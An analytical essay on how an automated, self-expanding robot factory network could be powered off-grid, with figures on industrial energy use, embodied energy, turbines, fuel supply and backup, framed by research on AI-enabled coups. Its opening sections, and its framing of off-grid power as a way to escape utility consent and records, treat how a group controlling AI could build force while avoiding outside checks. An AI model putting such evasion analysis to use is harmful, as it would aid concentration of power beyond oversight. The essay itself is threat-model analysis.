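# Off-grid and behind-the-meter energy for a self-expanding robot manufacturing base

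## Why a growing robot factory network needs its own power

A self-expanding manufacturing base is a network of largely automated factories whose output includes more factories, robots and power plants. Nobody has built one. Ordinary industry also makes the machines that make machines, but it needs people to staff it, so the number of available workers limits how fast it can grow. If robots controlled by artificial intelligence (AI) did the work, a base could put most of its output into expansion, and energy would become one of the main limits on its growth. Factories usually buy electricity from the grid, the public network of power plants and lines. A base could also generate its own with solar panels and batteries, or with gas turbines, which burn natural gas to turn a generator.

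### A factory network as a route to power

The possibility matters because of a dispute about AI and political power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. Much of their concern is that a robot army might obey whoever programmed it, even when given an illegal order that human soldiers could refuse. This route to a coup needs no private industry, because the state itself buys the robots.

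A group might also attempt a coup by building its own weapons in automated factories. In *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Davidson whether a leader with sole access to the best AI could stage a coup on that advantage alone. Davidson thought the leader would most likely use the AI to get loyal systems into the army, and said it was "basically unclear" whether the leader could skip that step. Someone who accepts the stronger claims about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could imagine a group of automated factories, perhaps inside a military research project, quickly producing autonomous weapons that the official armed forces had never adopted. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, lists the rapid build-up of a secret military force as something a group with a huge lead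 in AI might attempt, but calls it "even more sci-fi" than a coup by automated armed forces. Davidson and 80,000 Hours both worry about AI-enabled coups, but they treat the factory scenario as secondary.

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, as 80,000 Hours points out, and a project that size has to persuade its workers that the work is at least acceptable. An AI workforce would remove that check by reducing the need for human workers.

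Davidson also argues that a small part of the army, perhaps a tenth, can carry out a successful coup, because its task is to convince the rest of the military that the outcome is already settled. I doubt this applies well to a private force. Officers hesitate when they suspect that their own colleagues have changed sides, and drones from an unknown factory would give them much less reason to suspect that. A group outside the army would have to rely more on strength and less on bluff, so it would need more weapons and more industry to make them.

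Davidson's example also has state backing, since a military research project comes with land, permits and an electricity supply. Energy becomes a serious question in the harder case, where a private group that controls advanced AI and some robots buys its first machines on the open market and tries to grow from there.

### The case that industry would stop it

Sceptics answer that physical industry is slow, and that anyone who builds a lot of it will attract attention. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues the first point using weapons production. Even if an AI produces a brilliant missile design, people still have to reconfigure assembly lines, find raw materials and hire skilled tradespeople, and general-purpose robots are still clumsy at much of the work. The essay cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and calculation have been easier to automate than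 handling objects.

That argument holds only while robots remain clumsy. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, disputes that this will last in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He notes that remotely operated arms have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, so the hardware for skilled physical work has existed for decades but lacked a cheap and competent operator. An AI that could do every remote office job, including real-time control and spatial reasoning, could be that operator.

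Even with perfect control software, parts would still limit robot production. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot output cannot rise much above its present trend until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, the compact gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, accurate movement at a joint, currently caps humanoid production at roughly 500,000 a year. That cap is about 30 times current output, and Epoch AI expects it to rise, so it seems unlikely to constrain one private group. The bigger problems for such a group are the wait for new factories and the small size of the current market, which makes fewer than 20,000 humanoids a year. An order for several thousand robots would take a noticeable share of that output.

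The second half of the sceptics' case is that aHUGE factory network would be exposed, largely because of its energy needs. Unlike software, which can move across a border in seconds, a large industrial site stays in one place and needs land, heavy electrical equipment and a great deal of power. Its owner would normally have to ask a utility for that power, and the utility could refuse, delay it for years or ask what it is for.

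### Why the argument turns to energy

Binder answers the claim that industry is slow using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that a fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. Electricity is a slow part of the build-out. In his model of the transition from today's economy, generation takes about four years to double and about two more to double again, because power plants need so much capital.

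*The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, a later part of Binder's series on the subject, compares sectors and finds that energy production limits growth more than any other sector does. Setting the cost of all energy in the model to zero raises the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, which shortens the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel then become the limit. (These doubling times are shorter than a year because the model runs factories at emergency levels and leaves out equipment that only serves human workers.) Energy limits growth considerably more in a version of the model that runs on solar panels.

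These results have limits as a guide to a private base. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is a podcast interview with Binder. The user who reposted it to the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is, which seems right to me. The calculation also describes a whole national economy. A small group would own a handful of the 402 industries and would have to buy from the rest or build them. Its rivals could automate too. Binder observes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production, but this holds between countries of similar size. A private base starts far behind any large state and needs many doublings to catch up.

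The group can avoid relying on a utility by building its own power plant. It then needs no utility's consent, does not wait for a connection and leaves no consumption record on a utility's meter. It still needs outside suppliers for gearboxes, steel and chips, as well as for the plant's panels, turbines and gas. But if this works, one fewer outside party has both the knowledge and the means to stop the project early.

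### Power, energy and averages

Power is the rate at which a machine uses or supplies energy, and engineers measure it in watts. Energy is the total amount used or supplied over time, so a 1,000-watt heater that runs for two hours uses 2,000 watt-hours, or 2 kilowatt-hours.

Factory power is measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour, so a plant that draws 10 MW around the clock uses 240 MWh a day. Batteries need both figures, because megawatts measure how fast a battery can deliver energy and megawatt-hours measure how much it can store. A battery rated at 10 MW and 40 MWh could run that plant for four hours.

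Average power is the energy used or produced over a year divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. A site that uses 876,000 MWh in a year averages 100 MW, even if it draws 150 MW on some afternoons and 60 MW on some nights.

Capacity factor is a plant's average power divided by its maximum rated power. A solar farm rated at 400 MW reaches that output only in strong sun. If night, cloud and low sun bring its average down to 100 MW, its capacity factor is 25 percent. A solar farm rated at 100 MW with the same capacity factor would supply only a quarter of what a 100 MW factory needs. The 400 MW farm's average output matches the factory's demand, but the farm produces nothing at night.

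The later arithmetic assumes a reference base that uses an average of 100 MW at the start and grows to 10 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. That is a hundredfold increase, or between six and seven doublings. The last doubling adds 5 GW, as much as the base's entire demand before it. This growth makes the power problem much harder, because a base that keeps doubling would outgrow each grid connection soon after getting it, whereas an ordinary factory can negotiate one connection and keep it for decades.

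### Off-grid, behind-the-meter and captive power

People often use these three terms as if they meant the same thing, but each describes a different fact about a site.

An *off-grid* site has no connection to a public electricity network. *Behind-the-meter* generation sits on the customer's side of the utility meter. Developers also use the phrase for sites that have no utility meter, so readers can't tell from the term alone whether a site has a grid connection. A *captive power* plant serves one industrial user. Some typical arrangements show how one of these terms can apply without the others.

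| Arrangement | Off-grid | Behind-the-meter | Captive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory with its own gas plant on site and a utility line for backup | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remote mine that runs entirely on its own generators | Yes | Yes, in the loose sense | Yes |
| Smelter whose own power plant sends electricity to it over public lines | No | No | Yes |
| Industrial park where several tenants share a plant behind one meter | No | Yes | No |

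Only the mine has run without power from the utility. A company that announces a large behind-the-meter plant has not shown that a site of that size can run off-grid, because the site may still draw power from the grid every night.

### What a grid connection provides, and what it costs

What the grid gives a factory is easy to overlook, since most of it never appears as a separate item on the bill.

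An off-grid base must provide its own backup power. Suppose the reference base, at its starting size, runs on four gas turbines of 25 MW each. When one breaks down, the base loses a quarter of its supply. To keep full power, it must own a fifth turbine that usually stands idle, and probably a sixth to cover maintenance. A grid-connected factory shares spare capacity with the grid's other customers.

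The grid also balances supply and demand from second to second. On an alternating-current network the two have to match continuously, or the frequency drifts and equipment disconnects to prevent damage. If a 20 MW furnace switches on at a 100 MW site with no outside connection, demand jumps by a fifth, and the site's turbines or batteries have to respond at once. On a network carrying 50,000 MW, the same furnace raises demand by 0.04 percent.

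Finally, the owner of a grid-connected site may be able to sell power the site does not need. At noon, the 400 MW solar farm from the earlier example produces 300 MW more than a steady 100 MW factory can use. Without a grid connection, the owner has to store the surplus, find extra work for the machines at midday or switch panels off, and every megawatt-hour lost makes the remaining ones more expensive.

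In exchange, the customer gives up time, control and privacy. A utility has to study a large new load before connecting it, and may have to build lines and a substation. *The Energy-Intelligence Hypothesis*, an essay by the venture capital firm Primary, notes that wires, transformers, connection rights and permits often take longer than the power plant itself. An investor's essay is weak evidence of how much longer, but such delays are a common reason for building gas plants on site. Once the line is live, the utility sets the terms of supply and can cut off power in a shortage or under a court order. It also learns the site's location, expected load and timetable from the application, and then tracks the load's growth through the meter.

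A site can combine a large captive plant with a small utility line for emergencies. It then needs fewer spare turbines, but it still has to apply for a utility connection and have a meter, and the line would cover a smaller share of the load each time the load doubled.

The reply to the sceptics therefore requires the base to do a utility's job as well as its own. Whether it can depends on three questions. Can a site of this size supply itself through nights, dark weeks and breakdowns? How fast can it grow, when every new panel, battery and turbine takes energy to make before it returns any? And can outsiders detect it, either from above or through records of its land, fuel and equipment? The answers depend on one another. For example, solar panels need no fuel deliveries but cover square kilometres of open ground, while gas turbines fit on a small plot but need a pipeline.

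## How much power the factories would use

A factory's energy use depends mostly on how much of the processing from ore to finished machine it does itself. Cutting and assembling purchased metal takes a few megawatt-hours per tonne of finished machinery. A base that also makes the metal and the chips needs several times as much energy per tonne, so it can build far fewer machines with the same 100 MW.

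Motors, computers and electrolysis need electricity. Most of the remaining demand is for heat, which factories today usually get by burning coal or gas. A base can make heat from electricity instead, but then its power plant has to supply that energy too.

Industry usually reports energy in gigajoules (GJ), and one megawatt-hour equals 3.6 GJ. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder points out that figures for the energy embodied in materials usually count electricity as the energy in the fuel needed to generate it, which is much more than the electricity delivered. These figures overstate what an all-electric base would need.

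### Materials and parts

Making a tonne of steel took an average of 20.95 GJ, or 5.8 MWh, in 2024, according to the *Sustainability Indicators Report 2025* (2025) from worldsteel, the industry's trade association. Making it from ore takes more than twice as much energy as making it from scrap. worldsteel's *Sustainability Indicators 2024 Report* (2024) gives 24.2 GJ a tonne for blast furnaces, which use ore, and 10.2 GJ for melting scrap in an electric arc furnace. A third route, which strips the oxygen from solid ore with a gas and then melts the iron electrically, takes 23.1 GJ.

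Blast furnaces make 72 percent of the world's steel, according to IRENA's *Iron and steel*. Their coal and coke supply both heat and the carbon that removes oxygen from the ore. A solar-powered base that replaced the coal with electric heat would still need hydrogen or some other substance to remove the oxygen. The base also shouldn't count on big energy savings from better technology. Energy use per tonne of steel fell from about 50 GJ in the 1960s, according to worldsteel's *Energy use in the steel industry*, but it has stayed close to 20 GJ since 2007.

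Aluminium needs more energy per tonne, and most of it has to be electricity. The World Economic Forum puts metal from ore at around 70 GJ a tonne and recycled metal at 5 percent of that. Smelters pass a large current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten salt, and this step alone takes roughly 14 MWh a tonne. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* defines the industry's standard measure of smelting electricity. The measure stops where the liquid metal leaves the cell, and it excludes casting and the plants that make the carbon electrodes.

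Solar panels start as polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon that producers grow on electrically heated rods at about 1,100 °C. *Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon* (Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold, 2025) reports that making the solar grade took 54.5 kWh per kilogram in 2024, down from 71 in 2018. Chips need purer silicon, which grows about half as fast, and the paper estimates that it takes about 110 kWh per kilogram. The polysilicon maker Wacker commissioned the study, though the solar figures come largely from the Chinese industry association.

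The average has probably fallen a little since. OPIS's *China Tightens Energy Standards for Polysilicon, Wafers* puts total energy use in 2025 at 6.8 kg of coal equivalent per kilogram of polysilicon, or about 55 kWh. InfoLink's *Polysilicon energy standard issued* estimates that electricity makes up around 90 percent of energy use, which implies about 50 kWh. InfoLink also describes a newer process that grows granules instead of rods and uses 3.7 to 4.2 kg of coal equivalent in total, or 30 to 34 kWh.

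The energy used to make battery cells is harder to estimate because factories differ so much. MiningSee's *Producing battery cells on a gigawatt hour scale* describes a simulated plant that uses 50 kWh for each kilowatt-hour of cell capacity when it makes 1 GWh a year, and 36 kWh when it makes 10 GWh. These figures cover only the cell factory, and mining and refining the lithium, nickel and graphite take additional energy.

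Chip factories, or fabs, use a lot of power for the weight of what they make. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC used 30,990 GWh of energy in 2025, an average of 3.5 GW, and bought 93 percent of it as electricity, according to its *2025 Sustainability Report*. Fabs build chips on silicon discs called wafers. Alliance for Water Stewardship's *TSMC Advanced Fab 3 Taoyuan Certification Report* (2025) puts TSMC's 2024 capacity at more than 16 million large wafers. Dividing the company's electricity use that year by this capacity gives about 1,600 kWh per wafer. Advanced chips take more. TSMC used 34.7 kWh in 2025 for each layer of circuitry it patterned on a wafer, so a wafer of chips with 80 layers would need nearly 2,800 kWh.

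The energy needed to make glass and machined parts varies too widely for one good average, but rough values are enough here. Flat glass takes roughly 5 to 8 GJ (about 2 MWh) a tonne, nearly all of it as heat. If a machine tool draws 10 kW on average and finishes 5 kg of parts an hour, it uses 2 kWh per kilogram, or 2 MWh a tonne. Intricate parts could easily take five times as much.

The table shows how much of each product 100 MW could make in a year if a site made nothing else.

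| Product | Energy used | One year's output at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Steel from ore | 6.5 MWh per tonne | 135,000 tonnes |
| Steel from scrap | 2.8 MWh per tonne | 310,000 tonnes |
| Aluminium (smelting electricity only) | 14 MWh per tonne | 63,000 tonnes |
| Solar-grade polysilicon | 50 MWh per tonne | 17,500 tonnes |
| Flat glass | 2 MWh per tonne | 440,000 tonnes |
| Battery cells (cell factory only) | 36 MWh per MWh of capacity | 24 GWh of capacity |
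| Chips | 1.6 MWh per wafer | 550,000 wafers |
| Simple machined parts | 2 MWh per tonne | 440,000 tonnes |

### Robots and their computers

Humanoid robots use little power. *Stay Seated*, a 2026 paper on a humanoid that rides a wheeled chair, reports that the Unitree G1, a small Chinese model, drew 111 watts from its battery while standing and 101 watts while sitting. Each figure comes from a single one-minute trial. Taking the weight off the robot's legs saved only 10 watts, which suggests that electronics account for much of the idle draw. At 111 watts, its 421 Wh battery would last 3.8 hours, so a robot on duty for 24 hours would need about six charges.

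Robots use more power working than standing, but there is little data from real machines. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports hardware tests covering 258 metres of steady walking by a 33 kg G1. Researchers measure walking efficiency by cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by the robot's weight times the distance it covers. A robot of that mass walking at 1.2 metres per second with a cost of transport of 0.5 would use about 200 watts.

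Robot arms lose much of their power inside the joints. *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1* (Deniz, Vega and Parsons, 2026) fitted a power model to measurements of the G1's left arm. Friction dominated consumption at most joints, but heat in the motor windings dominated at the elbow and one shoulder joint. Winding losses rise with the square of the torque, so a robot that lifts heavy parts all day would use much more power than the G1 does.

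Binder assumes about 1 kW for a robot that installs solar equipment outdoors. Large industrial arms draw from under 1 kW to several kilowatts, depending on load and speed. An average of 500 W across a mixed fleet seems reasonable, so 10,000 robots would draw 5 MW.

The computers could use more power than the robots. A computer inside each robot adds little. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which went on sale in 2025, draws at most 130 watts. But larger AI models could control the robots from a server room, where each AI processor would draw one to two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. One processor per robot would add about 15 MW for the fleet, and one for every ten robots would add about 1.5 MW. The base could also rent computing elsewhere for design and planning, which don't need instant responses.

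### What the reference base could produce

The estimate below is for how much machinery the reference base could make at its starting size of 100 MW. It assumes a mix of robots, machine tools and other factory equipment. Each tonne of output requires about a tonne of steel and a quarter-tonne of aluminium before machining waste, along with the chips from one wafer. These proportions are assumptions, as are the figures for machining, building services and minor materials.

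| Energy per tonne of machinery (MWh) | Buys metal and chips | Also refines, smelts and makes chips |
|---|---|---|
| Machining, forming and heat treatment | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Ventilation, compressed air and transport | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Robots and computers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Steel from ore | 0 | 6.5 |
| Aluminium from ore | 0 | 4.9 |
| Chips | 0 | 1.6 |
| Copper, magnets, plastics and the rest | 0 | 3.0 |
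| Total | 6.0 | 22.0 |
| Yearly output at 100 MW | 146,000 tonnes | 40,000 tonnes |

The first column includes 20 MW for 10,000 robots and their remote processors, one per robot. The 100 MW includes heat, on the assumption that the base produces all of it electrically. A base that burned gas in its furnaces would generate less electricity, but it would still have to obtain the energy for that heat.

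The base's output falls by nearly three quarters if it makes its own materials. Melting purchased scrap instead takes less energy. It adds about 3 MWh a tonne and leaves output at around 96,000 tonnes, provided the base still buys its chips and minor materials.

Even the lowest of these outputs is large compared with today's robot market. If the base bought its metal and put a tenth of its output into 100 kg humanoids, it would make 146,000 of them a year, more than seven times current world production.

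At 100 MW, buying looks much more practical than refining. The refining base would need only 10,000 tonnes of aluminium a year. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* describes a smelting cell that makes about 810 tonnes a year, so about a dozen would be enough, whereas commercial smelters run hundreds. The base would also need only 40,000 wafers a year, which is tiny for an advanced fab, and such a fab needs a full set of very expensive machines however few wafers it makes.

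At 10 GW, a base that still bought its chips would need 14.6 million wafers a year, not far below TSMC's entire capacity in 2024. No private customer could buy that many without displacing most of the chip industry's other customers. This estimate assumes one wafer per tonne, which may be too high for plain factory equipment, but even a fifth of that would make the base an enormous buyer. A base that keeps doubling would therefore have to make more of its own inputs, which would raise its energy use per tonne.

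### The energy built into factories and robots

The base also has to use energy to build each new factory before that factory makes anything. The ratio M is the embodied energy of the factories and robots divided by the energy they use in a year. If M is 1, building them took as much energy as running them for a year.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder does a closely related calculation for a smelting cell built to last one year. The cell's materials, which include 45 tonnes of carbon blocks, 27 tonnes of steel and 86 tonnes of concrete, embody 2.6 terajoules (TJ), or 2,600 GJ. About 62 TJ passes through the cell each year in the metal it makes, so in 16 days the cell handles as much energy as its materials embody.

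For existing American industry, the same method gives 38 days for aluminium, 42 for batteries, 84 for coating and heat treating, 235 for chips and 732 for trucking. These numbers are lower than M because the energy passing through a plant includes the energy suppliers used to produce its materials. Counting only the smelting cell's own electricity, about 41 TJ a year, raises the 16 days to 23.

The gap is much wider for machining, because a machine tool uses little energy compared with what went into the metal it cuts. At 22 MWh a tonne, the refining base's total from the table above, a 10-tonne machine tool takes 220 MWh to make. It draws 10 kW on average, or 88 MWh a year, so its M is 2.5. But it finishes 44 tonnes of parts a year, which embody about 960 MWh, so on Binder's measure it breaks even in 83 days.

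Robots have a lower M. At the same 22 MWh a tonne, a 33 kg G1 embodies about 0.7 MWh and uses 1 MWh a year just standing, so its M is about 0.75, or perhaps 1 after allowing for its electronics. M is probably near 0.1 for AI processors, because they draw so much power for their size.

Weighting these values by each activity's share of demand, with a value of 1 assumed for buildings and their services, gives an M of about 1.7 for the base that buys its materials. The refining base's M is lower, about 0.7, because smelters and steelworks dominate its demand and use a lot of energy relative to what it takes to build them.

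The higher figure for the buying base is a misleading guide to growth, because its suppliers use nearly three quarters of the energy needed to make its equipment. The base's own share equals about 0.5 years of its consumption. A central value of 0.7 years therefore suits both cases reasonably well, though the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.4 years.

Much of that uncertainty comes from operating hours. Binder's industrial figures assume factories that run almost around the clock, and a factory that ran half as many hours would have twice the M. A base that ran its machines only in daylight would also have a higher M. Design could lower M, since most of the plants in Binder's minimal designs are one to six times lighter than their present-day counterparts, relative to the energy passing through them, but nobody has built them. The figures for existing industry are also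 limited, because each one averages many different processes by dollar value.

### Which processes can stop

How much backup power an off-grid site needs depends on how much production its factories would lose in an outage. Some factories can resume work an hour after losing power, while others can lose months of production.

Machining and assembly are among the easiest processes to interrupt. A sudden power cut may spoil the part on the machine, but with a few minutes' warning the controller can finish the pass and stop safely. Arc furnaces melt scrap in batches and can wait between them. Robots can run on their batteries, and a computer that saves its progress regularly loses only the work since the last save. Polysilicon production is harder to interrupt because each batch takes more than a day to grow, and a long outage would probably ruin it.

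Aluminium smelting is the classic example of a process that cannot stop. The current that separates the metal also keeps the bath molten at about 960 °C. If the current stops, the bath and metal freeze, and the solid bath barely conducts, so operators can't restart the cell just by switching the power back on. Damage becomes catastrophic after three to five hours without power, according to unnamed studies cited in Metalnomist's *Alcoa San Ciprian Power Shutdown Threatens Smelter Restart Plans* (2025).

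A power cut in August 2010 stopped all 444 working cells at Qatalum, a smelter in Qatar. Workers had to clean solid metal out of the cells by hand and machine, and an analyst quoted in MEED's *Qatalum start-up delayed by six months* expected full production to slip by at least six months. But Dubai's smelter recovered from a similar incident in 2008 within two and a half months, according to an expert quoted in MEED's *Qatalum to lose $585m if smelter remains out of action*.

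The Al Taweelah smelter in Abu Dhabi shows how long recovery from a shutdown can take. Iranian strikes forced an emergency shutdown on 28 March 2026, and Liu (2026) reported in *Al Taweelah smelter faces 12-month recovery after facility damage* that restoring every cell could take up to twelve months. By August the plant was running at 18 percent, according to Mining Weekly's *EGA's Al Taweelah aluminium smelter running at 18%*, and its owner expected a full return in early 2027. The strikes also damaged the site, so the power loss explains only part of the delay.

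A planned shutdown avoids the worst damage but still takes months to reverse. In March 2026, Qatalum's gas supplier warned that deliveries would stop, and the smelter began an orderly shutdown of its cells. Steel Technology's *Qatalum initiates controlled shutdown of aluminium production* (2026) put a full restart at six to twelve months. SMM's *Qatalum Shifts from Full Shutdown to 60% Capacity* reports that Qatalum later chose to keep running at 60 percent of capacity.

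Glass furnaces have a similar weakness. A large one holds molten glass at around 1,500 °C and normally runs for more than a decade without cooling. If it goes cold, the glass sets and the brick lining shrinks and can crack. Reheating also has to be slow to avoid cracking the lining, and Binder allows one to two weeks to heat the lining of a high-temperature plant. A gas-fired furnace needs electricity mainly for fans, controls and cooling, so a small backup generator can protect it, but an all-electric furnace needs enough backup power to keep the whole melt hot.

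In a fab, a power dip lasting a fraction of a second can ruin wafers, because vacuum, gas flows and temperatures drift out of range together. A longer outage stops the fans that keep dust out, and engineers then have to clean and recalibrate the machines. Most of the equipment survives, unlike a frozen smelting cell. Safety equipment also has to stay ready, so TSMC traditionally kept even its spare exhaust-treatment units at 700 to 1,000 °C. Letting the spares cool while the main units worked normally saved 85 GWh, about what a steady 10 MW load uses in a year.

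The refining base's smelting cells would draw about 16 MW and its fab about 7 MW, so nearly a quarter of its demand could not go without power for long. A base that bought its metal and chips would have almost no such load.

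## Gas turbines and other fuel-burning plants on site

A power plant that burns fuel runs at night and in any weather. It would solve most of an off-grid base's power supply problem for as long as fuel kept arriving.

### The machines

In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes air, burning fuel heats it, and the expanding gas spins a shaft that drives the compressor and a generator. A simple-cycle plant releases the exhaust at around 500 °C, losing more than half of the fuel's energy. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine, and so generates up to 50% more electricity from the same fuel.

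Heavy-duty turbines are large and designed for power stations. Aeroderivative turbines are adapted aircraft engines, which are lighter and start faster. Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders, as a car engine burns petrol. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction across a hot ceramic plate, without a flame.

| Plant | Efficiency | Size of one unit | Start time | Cost of whole plant, per kW |
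|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbine, simple cycle | 35–43% | 50–500 MW | 10–30 minutes | $1,700 |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 36–42% | 5–100 MW | 5–10 minutes | $1,500–2,000 |
| Combined cycle | 50–62% | 100 MW and up | One to several hours | $2,000–2,500 |
| Reciprocating engine | 40–48% | 0.5–20 MW | 2–10 minutes | $1,500–2,000 |
| Fuel cell | 50–60% | About 0.3 MW | Many hours from cold | $3,000–5,000 |

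The consultancy E3 expects simple-cycle plants that open in 2030 to have a median cost of about $1,700 per kilowatt, and combined-cycle plants $2,500. The American Public Power Association reports that recent combined-cycle projects cost about $2,000 per kilowatt, compared with $1,116 to $1,427 for plants due in 2026 and 2027. The other costs in the table are rough because buyers seldom publish what they paid.

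### Running without a grid

An *islanded* plant supplies its own customers with no link to a wider network, so it has to hold the frequency of its alternating current by itself, at 60 cycles a second (60 Hz) in the United States. A generator's frequency depends on how fast it spins. If demand exceeds supply, the difference comes out of the energy stored in the spinning shafts, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

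The frequency initially falls at a rate of ΔP × f / 2E, where ΔP is the shortfall in megawatts, f is the normal frequency and E is the energy in the shafts in megajoules. Suppose the reference base runs five 25 MW turbines at 20 MW each, and one fails. If each of the remaining four stores 75 megajoules, a typical amount for its size, the frequency falls by 20 × 60 / 600, or 2 Hz a second. Turbines often disconnect at around 57 Hz to protect their blades, so at that rate the other four would shut down too after about a second and a half.

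Those four generators have just enough spare capacity to replace the lost 20 MW. Their governors, the controls that feed in more fuel as the shaft slows, add power in proportion to the fall in frequency, so the generators share the extra load evenly. But they need several seconds to reach full output, so a battery has to cover the shortfall or a fast switch has to cut off less important equipment. A 20 MW battery running for ten minutes would deliver only 3.3 MWh, and by then a spare turbine could be running.

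A sudden rise in demand has the same effect as a failure. Switching on the 20 MW furnace from the earlier example would lower the frequency at 1.6 Hz a second with all five turbines running. Computers training AI models can also cause sudden changes in demand, because thousands of processors start and stop heavy calculations together. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* cites a Google chart in which the load swings by about 15 MW at an AI data centre and 1.5 MW at an ordinary one. A base that only ran trained models to control its robots would probably have much smaller swings.

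The number of spare turbines depends on how often they break down. If each one is available 95 percent of the time and they fail independently, the base would fall short of 100 MW for this many hours a year:

| 25 MW turbines owned | Total capacity | Hours a year below 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 MW | 1,600 |
| 5 | 125 MW | 200 |
| 6 | 150 MW | 20 |
| 7 | 175 MW | 2 |

Six 25 MW units would suit a base that only machines and assembles parts, since it can safely shut down that equipment. A base with smelting cells would need a seventh, or a firm rule that the cells get power first. Using smaller generators reduces the spare capacity needed. Thirteen 10 MW engines, 130 MW in all, would fall short for about 27 hours a year, usually by only 10 MW. The percentage of spare capacity needed also falls as the base grows. At 10 GW, about 9 percent extra capacity in 25 MW units would be as reliable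 as 50 percent at the start.

That calculation ignores failures that hit every machine at once, and an interrupted fuel supply is the most obvious of these.

### Fuel for 100 megawatts

A plant that delivers 100 MW at 40 percent efficiency burns gas at a rate of 250 MW, which is 6,000 MWh, or 21.6 terajoules, a day. A cubic foot of pipeline gas contains about 1.09 megajoules, so the plant needs roughly 20 million cubic feet a day. A turbine with an advertised efficiency of 40 percent would need about 22 million, because manufacturers usually leave the heat in the exhaust's water vapour out of their efficiency figures, while gas sellers include it in the energy content of the gas. At 10 GW, the base would burn 2 billion cubic feet a day, nearly 2 percent of American gas production.

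If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, fuel for 100 MW costs about $30 million a year. A combined-cycle plant with an efficiency of 55 percent would save about $8 million of that, but at E3's prices it would cost $80 million more to build, so it would take ten years to recover the extra cost. A utility can wait that long, but for a base meant to double every year or two, the money would be better spent on additional simple-cycle turbines.

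A pipeline is the usual way to deliver this much gas. A pipe 20 to 25 centimetres across can carry 20 million cubic feet a day, and building a short branch from an existing main is a modest job. Supplying 10 GW would be a major project, requiring a pipe about a metre across. The Mountain Valley Pipeline in the eastern United States has about that capacity. Federal regulators approved it in October 2017, but it opened only in June 2024, after years of lawsuits and an act of Congress ordering its completion. Gas Processing News' *GE Vernova expects 80 GW of gas turbine contracts by year's end* (2025) lists pipelines, especially those that cross state lines, among the biggest obstacles to new gas plants.

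A pipeline replaces the electric utility with another outside supplier, the gas company, which has to agree to the connection, meters the flow and can shut it off. Delivery can also fail when demand is high. In February 2021, a deep freeze in Texas cut gas production just as demand for heating peaked, and many power plants lost their fuel. Some turbines can switch to diesel, but generating 100 MW burns about 600,000 litres a day, so even three days of backup needs a tank farm holding about 1.8 million litres.

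Trucks can carry gas as a liquid at about −160 °C. One tanker holds the equivalent of roughly 830,000 cubic feet of gas, so the reference base would need 24 deliveries a day. That is feasible for a while, and remote mines run on trucked fuel, but liquefying the gas makes it more expensive. At 10 GW the base would need 2,400 tankers a day, which rules out trucking.

A site beside a gas field could take fuel straight from the wellhead. The best new shale wells in Pennsylvania or Louisiana can produce 20 million cubic feet a day at first, enough to generate 100 MW. Output commonly falls by more than half within a year, so the base would have to keep adding wells to maintain its supply. It would also have to remove water and any corrosive gases before the fuel reached the turbines. Growing to 10 GW this way would require well over a hundred wells, each with its own permit, and would make the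 base a large gas producer.

### The queue for turbines

A buyer who wants a large turbine now has to wait years. GE Vernova, the American manufacturer, had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract in mid-2026, made up of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reserved production slots (Turbomachinery Magazine, *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW*, 2026). The company expected its output to reach 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. At 20 GW a year, the queue would last almost six years, which is consistent with the 2031 delivery date for new reservations reported in Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). The wait could be shorter if some customers give up their slots.

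The queue has grown since then. According to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), GE Vernova expected at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year, and an average price per kilowatt nearly 50 percent higher than in 2025. Jaffe (2026), writing for the energy training company EUCI, put the backlogs of GE Vernova's main competitors at 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines alone.

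Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* forecasts that a turbine will cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, nearly three times the 2019 price. The consultancy estimates that turbines make up 20 to 30 percent of the cost of a combined-cycle project, which implies $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt for the whole plant, in line with E3's figure. One buyer paid GE Vernova $25 million just to reserve a single turbine for a plant due to open in 2030, according to Latitude Media's *Gas turbine prices are up and aren't going down anytime soon*.

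Wood Mackenzie identifies the hottest turbine blades as the critical bottleneck, so building more assembly halls would not clear the backlog quickly. Manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal of metal to survive the heat, and only a few suppliers can do this at scale.

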